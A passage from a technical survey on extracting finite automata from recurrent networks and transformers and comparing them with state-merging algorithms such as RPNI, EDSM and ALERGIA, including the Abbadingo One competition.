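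Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, proved that small weights and a squashing function such as the logistic make a network a contraction, which a definite memory machine can approximate. The state of such a machine is just the last L symbols, for some fixed L. This bias also has an advantage, because for networks that contract by a fixed factor, enough examples guarantee a small error on new ones, whatever distribution the examples come from. Recurrent networks in general have no such guarantee. Tiňo and Hammer (2003), in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that the state vectors of untrained networks with small weights form fractal clusters, with a dimension bounded by a scaled entropy of the source of the strings. A fractal set of states like the one Pollack found is therefore not by itself a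 sign that a network has learned something complicated.

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004), measured how well a recurrent network can predict without training. They clustered the state vectors of a network with 16 recurrent units and fixed random weights, counted which symbol followed each cluster in the training sequence, and used the counts to predict the next symbol in a test sequence. They compared these predictions with those of fully trained networks and of a Markov model, which predicts from the most recent symbols and here looked further back only where that helped. The score is the average surprise per symbol, which is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for guessing evenly among the four symbols.

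| Sequence | Markov model | Clusters, untrained network | Trained network | Clusters, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the activity of a chaotic laser | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Nested strings such as 1243, where 3 closes 1 and 4 closes 2 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

On the laser sequence, training improved the score by only 0.03 over clusters from a random network. On the nested strings, the best possible score was 0.477, and training closed about four fifths of the gap between the untrained network and that limit. A good score from a trained network could therefore come from training or from structure the network had before training, so Tiňo and his co-authors recommended always comparing with models extracted before training.

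Studies in the early 1990s seldom compared the automaton extracted from a trained network with one extracted from the same architecture with its initial weights, using the same method and number of regions. The comparison takes little work and shows how much of the accuracy was there before training. High fidelity does not make it unnecessary, because the machine that Jacobsson extracted from an untrained network with 1,000 units also matched that network on every recorded input.

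### Testing states by their futures

Kolen's definition of a state can serve as a test. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) used the Myhill–Nerode theorem to build two measures for models that predict the next symbol. The first takes two strings that lead to the same state of the true automaton and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. For "no 000", the strings could be 1 and 0101, which both lead to A. The second takes two strings that lead to different states, such as 0 and 00, and checks whether the continuations the model allows after one but not the other are the right ones. Neither measure needs the model's internal activations, so both work for transformers.

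Vafa's group trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York, where the state is the taxi's position. Almost every next turn the models proposed was legal, and a classifier could usually read the position from their activations. But the models did much worse on the equivalence tests, and their routes often failed when they were forced to take detours. The share of legal next turns did not reveal these failures. Passing the equivalence tests is evidence that the model treats histories as the automaton does, at least for the sampled pairs and continuations, but it doesn't show where in the model the state is stored.

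In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), Yifan Zhang and colleagues studied transformers that write out intermediate steps while tracking a changing state. They found groups of neurons in late layers that corresponded almost perfectly to individual states, and took this as evidence of an implicit automaton. Writing out the steps gives a transformer something like a recurrent network's loop, because each symbol it writes becomes input for the next step.

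Without such steps, a transformer can compute an automaton's final state in a different way. Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. One mechanism they found resembles a known construction that combines neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then combines neighbouring rearrangements, and so on, so that eight swaps need three rounds. The same method works for "no 000", because each symbol is a function from the four states to themselves, and functions can be composed in pairs. Such a network may agree with the automaton on every string without ever passing through the automaton's states in order, in which case the automaton correctly describes what the network computes but misdescribes how.

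The main worry with transformers is still long strings, as it was with recurrent networks in the 1990s. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) note in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that earlier work had shown transformers' weakness at state tracking mainly through failures outside the training distribution, such as on longer inputs. They instead compared how much data transformers and recurrent networks need to learn such tasks.

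### Changing the state

The activations may also contain a pattern that the network doesn't use. A direct test is to change the pattern and see whether the output changes as predicted. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board in the activations and altered it as if a piece had a different colour. The model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board.

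Researchers in the 1990s seldom tested an extracted automaton by overwriting the network's state vector, although this is easy to do. The obvious experiment, replacing the whole vector with one from another string, is uninformative because the state vector is all the network carries forward. If one replaces the vector after 0 with the vector after 00, the network continues exactly as if it had read 00.

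Two other changes do add information. One is to replace only the units that supposedly hold the state. The other is to nudge the state in a particular direction. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained classifiers to read from an LSTM's state whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. They then nudged the state in the direction the classifier indicated, and the network got better at choosing between singular and plural verbs. Elman had used principal component analysis to find such a direction in his successful network, but he did not move the state along it to see whether the network's verbs changed.

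The other change is to start the network at a point that no short string produces. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth did this in effect when they searched from the centres of clusters, and Jacobsson proposed it as a way to check doubtful parts of an extracted machine. In the hand-made network for "no 000", the automaton at q = 3 has a rejecting state for all vectors with a high x and a middle y, and a 1 leads from that state back to itself. But if the network starts at (0.70, 0.50), inside this region, a 1 moves the vector to about (0.48, 0.55), outside the region, and the network accepts. This single step reveals the leak, which otherwise first appears on the nine-symbol string 000111111.

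For a small network, one can check every point of a rectangular region by calculating only what happens at its corners. When the symbol is fixed, each unit's total input is a weighted sum of the old activations plus a constant, in both first-order and second-order networks, and the logistic function is increasing, so each unit's largest and smallest new values occur at corners. A latch with H = 8, for example, maps 0.9 to 0.961 and 1 to 0.982, so everything between 0.9 and 1 stays there. These two calculations prove that the stored bit survives any number of consecutive symbols that are not meant to change it. Carrasco and colleagues used intervals in this way to choose weights for programmed networks. If a region fails the check, the network may still be sound, because the corner that failed may be unreachable by any string. If every region passes for every symbol, and each lies on one side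 of the accept threshold, the automaton is faithful to the network on all strings.

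## Comparing networks with algorithms that merge states

State-merging algorithms build an automaton directly from labelled strings, so a researcher who only wants the automaton doesn't need a network. Researchers developed these algorithms in the same years as the work on networks. Kevin Lang, one of the main contributors, was a colleague of Giles at the NEC Research Institute.

### From a tree of strings to an automaton

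Suppose the sample for "no 000" consists of five accepted strings (0, 1, 00, 01 and 001) and three rejected ones (000, 0000 and 0001). The program first arranges them in a prefix tree with nine nodes, including the start node for the empty string. The tree classifies these eight strings correctly but does not classify any others.

The program then takes the nodes in order of length and tries to merge each one with a state it has already kept. A merge can give one state two successors on the same symbol, which makes the machine nondeterministic. The program restores determinism by folding, which means merging those successors, then their successors, and so on. If folding puts an accepted string and a rejected string in the same state, the program undoes the merge.

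| Node | Merge the program tries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | with the start | 00 and 000 fold into the start as well, and their labels differ, so 0 stays a separate state |
| 1 | with the start | no conflict, so they merge |
| 00 | with the start | 000 folds into 0, and their labels differ |
| 00 | with 0 | 000 folds into the same state as 00, and their labels differ, so 00 stays separate |
| 01 | with the start | no conflict, so they merge |
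| 000 | with the start, 0 or 00 | all three accept, so 000 stays separate |
| 001 | with the start | no conflict, so they merge |
| 0000 and 0001 | with the start, 0 or 00, then with 000 | only the merge with 000 works |

The four remaining states are A, B, C and D of the minimal automaton.

This procedure is RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992. Soubki and Heinz (2023) explain in *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages* that RPNI runs in polynomial time and is guaranteed to find the right automaton if the data include a suitable set of strings, called a characteristic sample. Gradient training has no comparable guarantee. The eight strings are a characteristic sample for "no 000", and RPNI will still find the right automaton if more correctly labelled strings are added.

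The guarantee does not cover samples that lack some of the necessary strings. If the string 0 is missing from the eight, its node has no label, and the program merges the node for 0000 with it. The resulting automaton still has four states and fits the other seven strings, but it rejects 0 and accepts 00000.

Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's 1973 algorithm also merges the nodes of a prefix tree, but its proof requires every string up to a certain length. In *Random DFA's Can Be Approximately Learned from Sparse Uniform Examples* (1992), Lang ran it on a small random part of such a set. When the target was also random, the algorithm often found an approximately correct automaton. This does not contradict the NP-hardness proofs, which concern targets and samples chosen by an adversary. Yoav Freund and colleagues proved in 1993 that a learner can approximately learn any automaton whose states have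 random labels if it sees after every symbol whether the string so far is accepted.

### Merging the best-supported pair first

With sparse data, there is seldom enough evidence to confirm that a merge is right. A wrong merge also forces other wrong merges through folding, so early mistakes multiply. Rodney Price addressed this with evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), which counts the agreeing pairs of labels in each possible merge and carries out the merge with the most first.

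Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998), in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, calculate how much evidence is needed to trust a merge. If each comparison has an even chance of exposing a wrong merge, the probability that t comparisons all miss it is 1/2^t. Building a 64-state automaton over two symbols takes at most 65 merges. The chance that all 65 are right is about 94% with ten comparisons per merge, but about 13% with five.

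EDSM lacks RPNI's guarantee, and it fails on the eight strings above. The sample has no label for the empty string, so merging 1 with the start state compares no labels, while merging 1 with 0 or with 00 compares one. EDSM therefore chooses a wrong merge, and the resulting automaton rejects 100. The method needs thousands of strings to accumulate evidence for correct merges.

### The Abbadingo One competition

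Lang and Barak Pearlmutter posted a set of learning problems on the internet in March 1997, with token prizes of $1,024. They wanted methods that could handle larger automata and sparser data. The targets were random automata with about 64, 128, 256 or 512 states. The training strings were a random sample of all strings of up to 15 symbols for the smallest targets and up to 21 for the largest.

Contestants in Abbadingo One had to label 1,800 new strings for each problem. The server reported only whether at least 99% of their labels were right, so they could not use test scores to improve their programs. According to the competition's website, someone solved the first problem within three days. About 25 people submitted answers, and the table shows who first solved each problem.

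| States | Most strings | Fewer strings | Fewest strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,478: Juillé, beam search | 2,499: Juillé, beam search | 1,521: Juillé, EDSM with search |
| 128 | 10,723: Juillé, beam search | 7,553: Juillé, beam search | 4,382: unsolved |
| 256 | 28,413: Price, EDSM | 19,834: Juillé, EDSM | 11,255: unsolved |
| 512 | 87,500: Price, EDSM | 60,000: Price, EDSM | 32,500: unsolved |

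Hugues Juillé's beam search took too much computing time for the larger problems. Price then solved the 512-state problems with EDSM, and Juillé solved the smallest of the sparsest problems by adding a search over EDSM's first few merges, so both won the competition.

Lang and his co-authors later ran EDSM on new random problems of the same sizes. With 512 states and 60,000 strings, its median error was about 0.04%, compared with 45% for Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm. With the sparsest training data, both algorithms were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing.

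EDSM's results also vary from problem to problem. On 1,000 problems with about 64 states and 2,000 strings, the standard version reached 99% accuracy on 379. A faster version, which compares fewer pairs of states, reached it on 311, and Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm reached it on 26. Running both versions of EDSM and keeping the smaller automaton raised the number to 423.

### How the networks compare in size, data and time

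No network solved an Abbadingo problem, and the network papers of the period mostly used their own target languages. Lang and his co-authors complained that work on neural networks and genetic search had concentrated on "tiny benchmarks" such as the Tomita languages, which made it hard to judge how well the methods would scale.

The number of training strings means little without the number of states in the target automaton. Lang and Pearlmutter counted automata to estimate the minimum number of labeled strings needed to identify a target. There are roughly 2^n·n^(2n)/(n − 1)! different automata with n states over two symbols, and s labels can distinguish at most 2^s of them. The estimated minimum is therefore 542 labels for 64 states and 5,862 for 512. The same formula gives 58 for ten states, the size of the random automaton in Omlin and Giles's extraction study.

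| Learner | Random target | Training strings | Multiple of the minimum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order network | 10 states | 1,000 | 17 | 0.84% |
| Automaton extracted from it | 10 states | 1,000 | 17 | 0.01% |
| EDSM | 64 states | 2,499 | 4.6 | 0.4% |
| EDSM | 512 states | 60,000 | 10 | 0.04% |

The rows come from different studies, so the errors aren't strictly comparable, but the networks had relatively more data and much smaller targets. Omlin and Giles trained networks on only 50 labeled strings. The formula gives a minimum of 58 for their automaton, so no method could reliably have recovered it from those strings.

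The difference in computing time is probably larger still. In 1991 Giles's group trained networks with ten state units on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. One pass through these strings with real-time recurrent learning takes about 240 million multiplications, and training can take hundreds of passes. Watrous and Kuhn worked backward from the end of each string, which reduces a pass to a few million multiplications. The prefix tree for the same strings has 1,000 nodes. The running time of Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the square of the number of states in the final automaton, or about 100,000 steps here.

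Those 1,000 strings also include every string of up to eight symbols. The algorithm was designed for complete samples of this kind, and it would very likely have found the ten-state automaton almost at once.

### A network that learned 512 states

Network researchers knew about this gap. Omlin and Giles had conceded that recurrent networks might not be the best tools for regular languages. Giles, Horne and Lin (1995), in *Learning a Class of Large Finite State Machines*, wrote that the machines that networks could learn were "too small to be competitive" with existing inference algorithms, and tried to close the gap by restricting the type of machine.

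Their targets were finite memory machines, which give an output after every symbol and whose state is determined by the last few inputs and outputs. The larger one remembers five inputs and four outputs, or nine bits, so it has 2^9 = 512 states. They gave the network the same nine bits directly, along with the current input, and fed back only its output. The network therefore had to learn only how the next output depends on these ten bits, not what to remember.

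For the 512-state machine, the network had 49 weights and needed to train on about 250 of the 2,046 strings of one to ten symbols to get all the others right. Only nine of the 1,500 training runs failed to converge. A second machine, with 256 states but a more complicated rule, was harder to learn. The network for this machine had 181 weights and usually made some errors on new strings even after training on several hundred.

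The larger problem was easier than its number of states suggests, because its output depends only on the current input, the input five steps earlier and the output four steps earlier. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten bits and 256 possible rules for each choice, so a program restricted to three-bit rules could have tried all 30,720 candidates. The network was not restricted in this way, but it had a great deal of help, and Giles and his co-authors called the task "in a sense a best case learning problem".

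*Learning a Class of Large Finite State Machines* (Giles, Horne and Lin, 1994), the earlier report on the same experiments, compares how much data a learner needs with and without assuming a finite memory machine. With that assumption, a learner can identify the target from the 2,046 strings. Without it, Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's guarantee may require all 131,071 strings of up to 16 symbols. However, Lang had already found that merging often works with far fewer strings than the proof requires. Giles, Horne and Lin did not run a merging program on their data, with or without the assumption, so the experiment shows that the right built-in assumption lets a network learn a large machine, but not that networks do this better than merging.

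### Searching for small automata

State merging has a direct competitor on small targets, an evolutionary search rather than a network. Lucas and Reynolds (2003) tested their search against EDSM on random automata and reported that it did better when the target had fewer than 32 states and the training data were sparse.

Bongard and Lipson describe the version in *Learning deterministic finite automata with a smart state labeling evolutionary algorithm* (Lucas and Reynolds, 2005). It fixes the number of states at 5n/4, where n is a guess at the target's size, and changes one random transition at a time. Like Tomita's hill-climber, it never accepts a change that makes the fit worse, but it accepts changes that leave the fit the same. Each state accepts or rejects according to the majority of the training strings that end there, so the search only has to find the transitions. After 10,000 changes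 without improvement it restarts from a new random table, and it stops after a million changes in all. According to Bongard and Lipson, it outperformed EDSM on targets of up to 16 states.

The networks' targets were mostly small, so EDSM is not always the strongest symbolic method to compare them with. For large targets, a search over whole transition tables has far too many possibilities. *Learning DFAs by Evolving Short Sequences of Merges* therefore combines evolutionary search with EDSM. The program evolves only the first few merges, uses EDSM to complete the automaton, and scores each sequence by the size of the resulting automaton.

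### Wrong labels and probabilities

The strongest argument for networks over state merging concerns imperfect data. RPNI and EDSM treat every label as correct. If someone mislabels 001 as rejected in the sample of eight strings, RPNI merges it with 000 and returns an automaton that rejects every string in which anything follows 00. More data alone won't fix this, because RPNI would add states to fit the wrong label along with the right ones.

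A network minimises its average error, so one wrong label among thousands has little influence unless training continues until the network has memorised it. This is why Giles's group could train networks on exchange rates, where even the best prediction was wrong nearly half the time. Learners other than networks can also tolerate occasional errors, as the majority rule of Lucas and Reynolds does. According to Lucas (2004), in *GECCO 2004 Competition Results*, Jonatan Gomez won the contest on learning automata from noisy data at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation.

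Merging can also handle probabilities. ALERGIA, which Rafael Carrasco and Jose Oncina published in 1994, learns from valid strings alone, as Elman's and Cleeremans's networks did. Instead of comparing labels, it compares how often each symbol follows two nodes of the tree. If strings pass through the nodes n₁ and n₂ times, it treats them as different when the two proportions differ by more than

√( ½ ln(2/α) ) · ( 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂ )

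where α sets how strict the test is.

In the strings described earlier, a fair coin chooses each symbol except the 1 that always follows 00. After 0, half the strings continue with another 0, and after 00 none do. If all the strings are at least three symbols long, half of them pass through the node for 0 and a quarter through the node for 00. With α = 0.05, the test needs about 90 strings to separate the two nodes. Cleeremans's group trained their SRN on 60,000 strings, though these came from the larger Reber grammar.

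The need for negative examples still limits RPNI and EDSM. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) applied both to records of what AI agents did while performing tasks such as repairing software. These records contain no rejected strings, so nothing contradicts a merge. EDSM merged everything into a single state that accepts any sequence, while the paper's version of RPNI merged hardly anything, leaving prefix trees of up to 59,510 states. ALERGIA could still use the data, since it needs only positive examples. *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026) presents a method that learns probabilistic automata by merging states as the data arrive and can correct its earlier mistakes.

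### Networks and merging on the same languages

*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) reports that EDSM is still considered the state of the art among programs that produce an ordinary automaton from a fixed set of labelled strings. Soubki and Heinz instead tested how well merging algorithms classify new strings, using RPNI, EDSM and ALERGIA on 1,140 of the languages in MLRegTest, a large benchmark of regular languages. Earlier work had tested neural networks on the same benchmark, so this is one of the few direct comparisons between networks and merging algorithms.

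The networks had higher average accuracy than each of the three merging algorithms. On average, the merging algorithms were right on 58.5% of the test strings after training on 1,000 strings and 65.5% after training on 100,000, when guessing would give 50%. On test sets of string pairs that differ by a single edit, they were right only about 54% of the time.

The length of the training strings explains at least part of this. The shortest has 20 symbols, and merging needs short strings. Two nodes near the start of the tree provide evidence about each other only if strings from both have exactly the same remaining symbols. With nearly 20 random symbols still to come, that almost never happens. When Soubki and Heinz added fewer than 1,000 shorter strings to each training set, the accuracy of RPNI and EDSM rose by nearly 15 percentage points.

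The networks were not retrained on the enlarged sets, so it is unclear which approach does better when short strings are available. Short strings may help networks too, since they helped both the second-order networks of Giles's group and the LSTMs that learned a^n b^n c^n.
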